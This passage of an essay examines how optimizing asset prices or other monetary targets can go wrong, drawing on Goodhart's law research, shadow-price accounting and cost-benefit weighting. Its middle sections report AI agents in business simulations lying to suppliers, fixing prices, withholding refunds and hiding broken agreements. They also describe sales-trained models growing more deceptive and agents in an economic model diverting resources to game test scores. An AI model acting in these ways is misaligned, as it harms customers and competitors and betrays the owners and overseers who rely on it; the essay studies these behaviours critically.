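The theorem assumes that giving up a little of an omitted good always frees something for the goal. This is true of many goods that never enter an asset price. Giving up the marsh would make room for houses, and a father who spent fewer afternoons with his daughter could do more paid work. Clean air fits less well, because visitors to a town breathe the same air as its residents, so a council can't save money by polluting only the visitors' air. An optimizer with more options might separate the two, for example by filtering the air inside every house and letting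 the air outside get dirtier, much as the fence separated residents from visitors in the park. The theorem also assumes that the optimizer never stops, but elections can stop a council and courts can stop a firm.

Rewarding a means as if it were an end can also do this much damage. Suppose an agent can spend its savings on a holiday worth 100 points, and then has to work for 99 days to save up again. It averages about 1 point a day. Now suppose the goal also gives 5 points for each day with savings in the bank, because savings make holidays possible. The agent then does best by never going on holiday. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) uses an example of this kind to prove that rewarding a means even slightly for its own sake can make an agent abandon the end. Wealth is also a means, so any target made of asset prices carries this risk.

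### Rare but enormous errors

A stronger optimizer also finds more of the options that the market has priced wrongly. Suppose a council uses market prices to choose among building plans whose actual values are spread evenly between $0 and $10 million. Prices are correct except for one plan in a thousand, which the market overvalues by between $50 million and $1 billion. A council that compares ten plans has a 1% chance of seeing an overvalued one, and the plan it picks is worth about $9 million on average. A program that compares 10,000 plans finds about ten overvalued ones and usually picks the one with the largest error. That plan is worth about $5 million on average, the same as a plan drawn at random.

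Errors are heavy-tailed if enormous ones are rare but much more common than a bell curve would allow. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) write the measure as the goal plus an error, M = G + ξ, and examine what happens to G as the optimizer selects for ever higher values of M. If G and ξ both follow bell curves, G keeps rising, although M slowly becomes less informative. If G has an upper limit and ξ is heavy-tailed, G rises at first and then falls back to its average among unselected options.

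Under their rule of thumb for heavy-tailed errors, narrowing the choice further than the top 14% of options can be counterproductive even if the correlation between goal and measure is 0.99. Narrowing it safely to the top 1% takes a correlation of about 0.99995, far higher than anyone could expect of a land price.

These results assume that the size of the error is unrelated to how good the option is. Asset prices probably violate this assumption, because some of the most effective ways to raise them are harmful, such as hiding pollution or forbidding new homes. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case where the most extreme errors occur with the worst outcomes. In this case, the expected value of the goal falls without limit as the measure rises, even though the errors have zero mean and the same small variance at every level of the goal.

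They also simulate a website that recommends content to a user whose tastes drift toward whatever the site shows. The measure underestimates this drift, but its correlation with the goal is 0.8. Out of 100,000 versions of the algorithm, the one that scored highest on the measure, with 61,099, scored 986 on the goal. The highest score on the goal was 56,539. The example is artificial, but an optimizer that changes what people want would create the same problem for a land price.

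*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* extends the analysis to errors that depend on the goal. If both follow bell curves and the goal varies more than the error, pursuing the measure still keeps raising the goal. In the paper's heavy-tailed example, large errors occur mostly when the goal is near its minimum, so pursuing the measure drives the goal down to that minimum. The goal falls faster when the tail is lighter, because large errors, though rarer, are more strongly associated with a bad outcome. Demanding ten times as much of the measure divides the expected goal by 100 with one heavy tail and by 1,000 with a somewhat lighter one.

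We therefore need to know which kinds of policy land or share prices are badly wrong about, as well as how often they are wrong. Nobody appears to have measured how the errors vary by kind of policy.

### A vending machine scored on its bank balance

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents by having them run businesses, has published some of the clearest evidence of what current systems do when money is the only score. In its main test, described in Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, an agent runs a simulated vending machine for a year. It orders stock, sets prices, pays daily fees, bargains with suppliers who may try to exploit it, and handles refund demands from customers. It starts with $500, and its score is its bank balance at the end of the year, averaged over five runs. In another version, the Vending-Bench Arena, several models run competing machines. The agent's instructions are to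 "do whatever it takes to maximize your bank account balance".

In February 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 finished with about $8,017, against about $5,478 for Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Inc. reports Andon Labs' finding that it had also colluded on prices and lied to suppliers and customers. According to Claude World, the model falsely told one supplier that it bought more than 500 units a month from that supplier alone, and obtained a 40% price cut. Claude World also reports that the model recruited all three competitors into a price-fixing cartel in the Arena, and that its review of the year listed "refund avoidance" as a success that had saved hundreds of dollars.

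The next models did not all behave worse. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8, tested in May, joined price cartels less often than its predecessors and showed none of their deception. It also earned less, partly because it was honest and partly because, as a post on Backlist notes, it was poor at defending itself against hostile agents.

Deception returned in June, in Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*. Anthropic's Fable 5 told a supplier about a cheaper offer that didn't exist, and planned to make a competitor dependent on it for stock so that it could dictate the competitor's prices. In the Arena, where it ran against Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, only Fable 5 proposed fixing prices. It formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of Andon Labs' other business simulations.

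Claude Opus 5 broke 11 truces in July's Arena runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol broke two and Kimi K3 broke one, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*. Opus 5 noted that price-fixing might be illegal under American law, but later proposed similar arrangements. Over six runs, it paid its customers $8.54. TechFeed adds that after Opus 5 abandoned one pact with Kimi K3, it did not disclose this for a week, while Kimi K3 faced lower prices from both competitors.

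These results are hard to interpret because the models sometimes recognize that the people in the simulation aren't real. In a talk published by AI Engineer (2026), an Andon Labs speaker described how Fable 5 considered withholding a refund for a faulty item because a simulated customer can't be harmed. A model that reasons this way might treat real customers better, or it might mistake them for simulated ones. The wording of the instructions also makes the results harder to interpret, because "whatever it takes" sounds like an invitation to play hard, and somebody who bluffs at poker isn't necessarily dishonest elsewhere. But telling an AI system to maximize a market value would be much the same instruction, applied to a different number.

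A bank balance is not an asset price, and scoring the agent on the sale price of the business instead can weaken or strengthen its reason to misbehave. Suppose refusing refunds adds $500 to the final balance, but angry customers reduce profit by $100 a year from the following year on. At a discount rate of 5%, the lost profit is worth $2,000, so a buyer who knew about the complaints would pay $1,500 less for the business. An agent scored on the sale price would therefore have a reason to pay the refunds. But if a cartel raises profit by $500 a year and buyers expect it to last, the price of the business rises by $10,000, while this year's balance rises by only $500. An agent scored on the sale price would then have a much stronger reason to fix prices.

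The results also don't establish that stronger models cheat more. Opus 4.8 was newer than Opus 4.6 and behaved better, and developers change much more than a model's abilities between versions.

### Training a model to sell

A cleaner test is to take one model and train it further toward a commercial goal. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) did this with two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. Each model read descriptions of electronic products from Amazon and wrote two sales pitches for each product. Twenty simulated customers said which pitch they preferred and why, and El and Zou trained the model on the winning pitches. In a second method, they also trained it to predict the customers' reasons. Another AI model then checked the pitches against the product descriptions.

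The paper's summary pairs a 6.3% rise in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but these two figures come from different training methods:

| Model | Trained on | Gain in win rate (percentage points) | Misleading pitches before | Misleading pitches after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | Winning pitches | 6.3 | 2.28% | 2.41% |
| Llama | Winning pitches and reasons | 5.9 | 2.28% | 2.60% |
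| Qwen | Winning pitches | 0.1 | 0.91% | 1.43% |
| Qwen | Winning pitches and reasons | 0.5 | 0.91% | 1.27% |

The gain is the percentage of the time that simulated customers chose the trained model's pitch over the original model's, minus 50%. El and Zou also showed real people pairs of pitches, one from the second trained version of Llama and one from the untrained model. People chose the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 cases.

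The 14% increase amounts to only about three more misleading pitches, since El and Zou tested the models on 1,024 products and the rate rose from 2.28% to 2.60%. One trained model, for instance, advertised a watch case as soft silicone when the description didn't mention silicone. Qwen's pitches became more misleading even though its sales hardly improved. Customers may have rewarded a confident style that happened to come with more false claims.

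El and Zou ran similar experiments with election campaigns and social media posts. Training increased harmful content in nine-tenths of their comparisons, even though they instructed the models to stay truthful. The largest increase was in Qwen's social media posts, where the rate of disinformation rose from 1.66% to 4.79%. Llama's rate fell from 7.78% to as low as 5.53%. Overall, these experiments are fair evidence that rewarding a model for winning customers or votes tends to make it somewhat less honest. They are little evidence about much stronger optimization, since El and Zou used small models and went through the training data only once.

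### Sellers who put down a deposit

The profit from dishonesty also depends on the rules of the market. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) simulated an online marketplace in which copies of GPT-4o played both sellers and buyers. A seller earned $4 on an honest high-quality item, $1 on an honest low-quality item, and $6 on a low-quality item sold as high-quality. Buyers learned the true quality only after paying.

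With customer ratings as the only restraint, the sellers made an average of 45.8 fraudulent sales per run. Lei and colleagues asked the sellers about their plans, and all of them said they would exploit the final rounds, when a bad rating would no longer matter.

In a second market, sellers could back a claim of high quality with an $8 deposit. A buyer could pay $1 to challenge the claim and would receive the deposit if it was false. If p is the chance of a challenge, a seller who cheats behind a deposit expects to earn:

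$6 − p × $8

This is less than the $4 from honest high-quality sales whenever p is above 25%. Once fraud cost them money, the same agents did much less harm while still pursuing profit. Fraudulent sales fell to 14.0 per run, sellers' profits rose by about a third, and buyers' gains nearly doubled, partly because buyers bought more.

Deposits gave weaker protection when Lei and colleagues told the sellers they were in a price war. Fraudulent sales averaged 8.0 per run with deposits and 9.8 without, too small a difference to mean much over five runs of each market.

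Deposits also work only if buyers can eventually tell what they bought. A car owner may know that the car runs again without knowing whether it needed the expensive repair. Erlei and Meub (2026) simulated markets like this with copies of GPT-5.1 in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*. When a liability rule forced sellers to fix the problem, customers were willing to buy, although sellers could still overcharge them. In longer simulations without that rule, letting customers recognize sellers who had treated them badly had small and inconsistent effects, and sellers kept cheating over 16 rounds unless instructed to care about the customers too. Neither deposits nor liability to customers would help people who never bought anything, such as a factory's neighbors.

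### Can prices restrain an AI agent?

In these simulations, the agents went too far in pursuing money for their owners. An agent might instead waste its owner's resources on its own aims, and competitive markets may then restrain it. Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, studies this in a model where firms hand their computing capacity to AI agents. Each agent values its firm's profit, but also a score that does nothing for the owner, such as one earned by passing a test without solving the problem behind it.

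If all the agents divert more computing power to the score, less is left for useful work, so firms want fewer workers and wages fall. Useful computing is now scarce and labor is cheap, so a little more useful computing is especially profitable, which gives the agents a reason to divert less.

Shared risk weakens this restraint. In Pinter's model, the more computing power the agents divert in total, the more likely it is that a disaster will destroy most of the economy's output, for example because unauthorized actions at one firm damage systems that others rely on. The disaster destroys profits but doesn't affect the agents' scores. If an agent diverts some of its capacity but not all, it does so up to the point where:

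share of profit the firm expects to keep × profit from a little more useful work = score from a little more diversion

Pinter gives an example in which a disaster destroys 99% of output. Three outcomes satisfy the condition:

| Capacity diverted | Chance of disaster | Share of profit firms expect to keep | Profit per extra unit of useful work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 14% | 86% | 0.2 |
| 35% | 83% | 18% | 0.3 |
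| 87% | 99% | 2% | 1.0 |

When agents divert 87% of capacity, extra useful work is about five times as profitable as when they divert 3%. But firms expect to keep so little of the profit that the agents go on diverting. Whether the economy ends up with low or high diversion depends on what the agents expect of one another. (The middle outcome is unstable, because a small change in expectations leads away from it.)

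Failures in this model can also grow suddenly. If the agents placed about 20% more weight on their scores, the outcome with low diversion would disappear, leaving only the one with high diversion. Someone watching the economy beforehand might see little diversion and conclude that the agents were nearly harmless.

Pinter chose these numbers to illustrate the mechanism, not to make a forecast. When Pinter asked leading AI models for plausible values, their central estimates implied a single outcome with relatively little diversion. This is reassuring only if those estimates are reliable, and Pinter presents the exercise as exploratory.

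The restraint also assumes that each agent is too small to affect wages. A single AI system that directed many firms would weigh how much diverting computing power lowers their wage bill against how much it raises the risk of disaster for all of them. Pinter finds that putting more firms under one system can increase or reduce diversion.

Even when it works, this restraint only steers agents back toward profit. That helps the owner of a software company whose agent has been gaming its tests, but it would not have helped the people living near DuPont's plant, because the company probably expected to earn more by polluting.

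## Can the target be repaired?

If a target fails because prices leave something out, a government can try to put a price on what is missing.

### Selling the missing things

Permits to pollute are the usual example. Suppose a factory has 1,000 tons of waste and saves $50 for every ton it releases instead of treating. Each ton released does $80 of harm, spread evenly over 1,000 neighbors. If the government gives the factory 1,000 permits, they are worth $50,000, and a target that counts them rises by that amount while the waste does $80,000 of harm. The price of a permit depends on what polluting saves the polluter, so it doesn't measure the harm.

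Giving each neighbor one permit doesn't solve the problem, even though the factory then has to buy their consent. A single ton does each neighbor only 8 cents of harm, so anyone who sells a permit for $49 comes out ahead, whatever the others do. Everybody sells, and each neighbor receives $49 and suffers $80 worth of harm. A trustee who held all the permits could refuse to sell for less than $80, but would first have to estimate the harm, which the price was supposed to reveal.

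The price of Hanson's tradable citizenships would reflect some benefits that land prices miss. A citizen who sold and left would also be paid, whereas a tenant priced out of Cambridge by decontrol got nothing. But a cleaner, like Derek with his book, might sell her citizenship for $200,000 only because she needed the money, and would then have no right to work in the country where she grew up. Any children she had afterwards would have to buy citizenship, and the better the country was run, the more it would cost. The government could give every newborn a citizenship, but if it were maximizing the total value of citizenships, it would have the same reason to limit their number as the council that issued only 400 building permits.

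In *What Is Liberal Futarchy?*, Hanson also suggests the opposite approach of counting only a few types of asset, such as land and citizenships, and hoping that few policies change their value relative to everything else. That may be a reasonable hope for a legislature that considers a hundred bills a year, but a program that compares millions of policies would tend to find the exceptions.

### Wealth at shadow prices

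Instead of creating markets, officials could replace each asset's market price with an estimate of its shadow price, which is what the asset contributes to welfare. The two prices can even have opposite signs. Another trawler in an overfished sea has a positive market price, but it may leave people worse off.

Arrow, Dasgupta and colleagues (2012), in *Sustainability and the measurement of wealth*, built national accounts on this idea. They define welfare across generations as:

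V(t) = ∫ U(C(s)) e^(−δ(s−t)) ds, from s = t to ∞

U(C(s)) is the welfare people get at time s from everything they consume, including leisure and the services of nature, and δ is the rate at which later welfare counts for less. If K₁, K₂ and so on are the amounts of each asset, the shadow price pᵢ is the increase in V from one more unit of asset i. For any small change:

change in V = p₁ × change in K₁ + p₂ × change in K₂ + …

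The right-hand side is the change in wealth at constant shadow prices. Wealth measured this way therefore rises exactly when welfare across generations rises. (To make the sum complete, Arrow and colleagues treat the passage of time as one more asset, which covers outside changes such as new technology.)

Valuing assets at constant prices removes much of the problem of inflation. A ban on building makes existing houses more expensive but adds no houses, so it adds nothing to wealth measured this way. In Lucas's orchard, news that a fifth of the trees would be dead by next year could raise the orchard's market value by 25%, but at constant shadow prices the dead trees count as a loss.

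The proof takes one line because the result follows directly from the definition of a shadow price, but the prices themselves are hard to find. An asset's shadow price depends on how scarce every asset will become, how well other assets could replace the one being priced, and how much later generations count. Suppose a country clears 1,000 hectares of forest to build factories that add $12 million to its wealth, and each hectare was worth $450 a year to people. At a discount rate of 5%, a hectare has a shadow price of $9,000, and clearing the forest makes the country $3 million richer. At 3%, the price is $15,000, and the country is $3 million poorer.

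Arrow and colleagues applied their method to the United States, China, Brazil, India and Venezuela for the years 1995 to 2000. They used market prices for some assets and made their own estimates where markets work badly. They found that health was worth more than twice as much as all other assets combined. Venezuela's wealth per person fell unless they counted improvements in health. To value an extra year of life, they started from estimates of how much people would pay to reduce their risk of death, which economists often infer from the extra wages in dangerous jobs. The largest item in the accounts therefore depends on an estimate that reasonable people could dispute.

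In 2011 the World Bank took a shortcut by forecasting consumption, on the assumption that it would grow at a constant rate, and adding up its present value. Arrow and colleagues object that this assumes the answer, because a country that is using up its forests and oil may be unable to keep growing.

Shadow prices are correct only for small changes, so they suit a statistician looking back over five years better than an optimizer choosing what to do. A town with ten wells might reasonably put a low value on one of them, but an optimizer that sold all ten at that price would leave the town without water. Anyone who could recalculate the prices after every large change could compare the policies directly, without measuring wealth. The council of Brueckner's closed town had the same difficulty.

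### Weighting gains by need

Even perfect prices for every good would leave the question of whose dollars count for how much. Governments that compare costs and benefits have a standard way to give poorer people more weight. The UK government's *Green Book* (2026), its guidance for judging public spending, uses this formula:

weight of a group = (national median income / group's median income)^1.3

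The incomes are adjusted for household size. The 1.3 measures how quickly the value of extra money falls as people get richer, as γ does in the orchard example. A group with half the median income gets a weight of about 2.46, and a group with twice the median gets about 0.41.

*Measuring economic efficiency using inverse-optimum weights* (Hendren, 2020) sets its weights equal to what it costs the government to give $1 to people at different incomes. If the US government gives $1 to people with very low earnings through tax credits, it spends about $1.15, because some of them change how much they earn to claim more. A $1 tax cut for the highest earners costs it only about $0.65, because they earn more and pay some of the money back in tax. With these weights, the old test of whether winners could compensate losers accounts for what the compensation would cost.

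Suppose a town's plan would raise landlords' income by $300,000 a year and cost tenants $100,000. The median income is $40,000 nationally, $80,000 among the landlords and $20,000 among the tenants.

| Weights | Landlords' gain | Tenants' loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $300,000 | $100,000 | +$200,000 |
| Hendren, using his main estimates for the richest and poorest | $195,000 | $115,000 | +$80,000 |
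| UK government | $122,000 | $246,000 | −$124,000 |

Only the British weights reverse the decision. Under Hendren's weights, a gain to the richest has to be about 1.8 times as large as a loss to the poorest to outweigh it, while the British formula requires the landlords to gain six times what these tenants lose. Both results can be right. Hendren's weights imply that the town could approve the plan and compensate the tenants through taxes, with money left over, but the British weights are a better guide if nobody is going to compensate them. Hendren's weights would also make existing American taxes look ideal, so anyone who thinks those taxes do too little for the poor has no reason to accept the weights as a measure of need.

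The exact exponent matters less here than the decision to use weights. The UK government's *Green Book supplementary guidance* on discounting has used 1.0 for the same quantity, and the plan still fails by $50,000 with that figure.

The US Office of Management and Budget included distributional weights in its 2023 version of Circular A-4, its guidance on cost-benefit analysis. It withdrew that version in February 2025 and reinstated the 2003 one, according to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* (2025). Viscusi, in *Viscusi Circular A-4 Peer Review Comments and Guidance for Future Revisions*, called the weights the most problematic part because they would stop cost-benefit analysis from serving as a test of efficiency. *What OIRA Peer Reviewers Advised Regarding Notable Proposed Updates to Circular A-4* (2025) describes the nine official reviewers as mostly opposed to the changes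 in this area. Britain avoids some of the dispute by requiring officials to show weighted and unweighted figures side by side.

It is hard to attach weights to an asset price. At a discount rate of 5%, the plan adds $6 million to the value of the landlords' property, but that figure doesn't measure what the tenants lost. A council could count houses in poor districts more heavily, but this would reward it for raising rents there. The council would need separate estimates of who gains and who loses, and an optimizer would look for flaws in those too. For example, medical students have low incomes now but will probably be rich later, so spending on them would score better than it should.

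### What the owners want

A company can serve its shareholders without maximizing its share price. Dierker and Grodal's goal, for example, takes into account what shareholders buy, while *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value* (Hart and Zingales, 2017) considers what they care about. People who pay extra for an electric car or free-range chicken may also want a company they own to give up some profit to avoid harming others.

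In their example, a company can earn $100 without polluting, or earn $150 and do $60 of damage. A shareholder who gives the damage a weight of λ, between 0 and 1, votes for the clean option if:

$100 > $150 − λ × $60, or λ > 5/6

The economist Milton Friedman argued in 1970 that companies should generally make as much money as they can within the law and ethical custom, and let shareholders support good causes themselves. That works when shareholders can undo the harm as cheaply as the company could have avoided it. Here they would have to repair $60 of damage with the extra $50. Hart and Zingales give the example of a shop that sells high-capacity gun magazines. If its shareholders worry about mass shootings, stopping the sales may do more good than donating the profits to gun control.

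Hart and Zingales therefore want shareholders to vote on such policies. Takeovers don't work as a substitute. Suppose the company plans to stay clean, so its shares are worth $100 in total. A bidder who cares only about money offers $120, and announces that anyone who refuses will get $110 once the bid succeeds. Each small shareholder does better by selling, whether the bid succeeds or fails, and none of them feels responsible for the result. The company becomes dirty even if most of its owners would have voted against it. Nobody has a similar incentive to clean up a dirty company, because a buyer would pay $150 for something that will then earn $100. (American law has since made this kind of bid difficult.)

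The DuPont case shows both the promise of this repair and its main weakness. Assuming a 10% chance of paying the penalties, going without the incinerator gained shareholders about $8.8 million and did at least $369 million of harm. Shareholders who gave that harm a weight of just 3% relative to their own gains would have voted for the incinerator. But they didn't know about the harm, and the executives who did had good reason not to hold a vote.

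Hart and Zingales raise several objections themselves. Managers could present whatever suits them as the shareholders' ethical wishes, and courts would find it hard to judge whether managers had served something as vague as shareholder welfare. Getting owners to agree takes time and effort. A clean company may also lose its customers to a dirtier rival, and its restraint could then increase pollution. However, Hart and Zingales suggest that competition can sometimes make the clean choice easier, because owners give up less when profits are small.

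An AI system that makes thousands of decisions a day also couldn't put each one to a vote, a problem that an ordinary company with a few contested policies doesn't have.

The optimizer would have to predict the owners' answers, and the way it described a choice could change what they said. People living near a company's plant would still depend on the goodwill of its owners, whose votes usually count in proportion to their shares.

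### Rights, distant goals and stopping early

One possible repair keeps the target but limits how the optimizer pursues it. Hanson suggests subtracting a penalty for violations of people's rights, perhaps equal to what people would pay to avoid them. He wonders whether asset prices already include this amount, and whether a government should care more about rights than its own people do. The larger problem is that people with little money would pay little, so the penalty for violating their rights would be small. If the penalty for a wrongful eviction were $50,000, the optimizer would still carry out one that raised land values by $60,000.

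An absolute prohibition avoids that calculation, but only for the actions it names. If a town forbids its council from banning new housing, the council can still require enormous plots or take ten years to approve each permit. The town could keep adding prohibitions or revising the target, but frequent revisions have a drawback under futarchy. *Ways to Choose A Futarchy Welfare Measure* explains that traders hold bets on the measure in force when they traded, so each revision adds another kind of bet that stays in circulation until officials have measured the result.

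Hanson's separate long-run goal, such as a million people living in space or a medical end to aging, addresses the low value markets give to later generations. He chose goals that a declining civilization could not reach. A reader objected that people have often sacrificed others for goals they considered sacred. A large weight on settling space would give a government a reason to neglect people who don't contribute to it. Another of Hanson's options is to score a nation only on whether it survives for a very long time. This would penalize extinction, which asset prices hardly do, but a miserable nation that survived would score as well as a happy one.

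Another kind of limit caps how hard the optimizer searches. In 2016, the AI researcher Jessica Taylor proposed a system, which she called a quantilizer, that chooses at random from, say, the best-scoring 10% of ordinary options instead of taking the very best. In the earlier example, a program that picked the highest-priced of 10,000 building plans usually got one that the market had overvalued, and its choice was worth about $5 million on average. If the program instead picks at random from the top 1,000, only about ten of which are overvalued, its choice is worth about $9.5 million on average.

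More generally, choosing at random from the top tenth of options can make a rare disaster at most ten times as likely as choosing at random from all of them. If one option in a thousand is disastrous, the risk is at most 1%. But a system that takes a 1% risk a hundred times has about a 63% chance of at least one disaster. This limit also helps only if most of the options are harmless to begin with. If a tenth of the policies on a council's list restrict building, they may well fill the whole top tenth. And a company that stops searching early may lose business to one that doesn't.

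### Property values as a gauge in Wisconsin

A government can also learn from property values without trying to raise them. By Brueckner's theorem, total property value peaks at the efficient level of spending. If, among similar towns, those that spend more have higher property values, the towns as a group are probably spending too little.

Deller and Maher (2009), in *Government, Effectiveness, Performance, and Local Property Values*, tried this on 1,830 cities, villages and towns in Wisconsin, using averages for 1998 to 2000. They allowed for population, incomes, ages, types of housing and other differences. In millions of dollars, their main result was:

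property value = 26.0 × yearly spending − 0.0272 × yearly spending² + other factors

For the average municipality, 10% more spending was associated with 4.7% more property value. Deller and Maher conclude that most places spent too little, despite Wisconsin's reputation for high taxes. The results varied by service. In Madison, the state capital, 10% more spending on culture and education was associated with 2.5% less property value. Deller and Maher suggest that the city was duplicating what its university and museums already offered.

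The equation gives absurd results if a council uses it to maximize property value. In the equation, property value peaks when a municipality spends about $478 million a year, whatever its size. Blanchardville, a village of 806 people, spent $667,000. To reach the peak, it would have to spend almost $600,000 a year for each resident. The separate estimate for administration implies, just as implausibly, that spending another $7,300 a year on administration would raise the value of Blanchardville's property by about $2.5 million.

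A likelier explanation is that places with more valuable property can afford to spend more. Unlike the comparison of close school bond votes, this method can't separate that from the effect of spending. Its largest recommended increases also go to places that already spend a lot relative to their taxable property. Turtle Lake, a village of 1,065 people, has a casino that employs about 900 people but is exempt from property tax, so the casino's value isn't counted as taxable property. The test implies that 10% more spending there would raise property values by 11.7%.

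Deller and Maher acknowledge other weaknesses in their study. It measures spending rather than services, so a town that wastes money looks the same as one that spends it well. Finding no relationship could have meant that every town was spending the right amount, that some spent too much and others too little, or that buyers weren't paying attention. The study also leaves out schools, which separate districts run.

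The test is still useful for deciding what to investigate. Madison's officials could have checked whether residents used the city's cultural programs or preferred the university's, and either answer would have been informative. But a test based on property values can't show whether a program helps tenants or visitors, or whether it has benefits that buyers overlook, like ventilation in schools.

It also works only while nobody has much reason to influence the result. If Wisconsin had paid councils according to their property values, some would have restricted building to raise them, and high values would no longer have been evidence of good services. This can happen even without a formal target, because a council that expects voters to punish it for falling property values already has a reason to keep them high.
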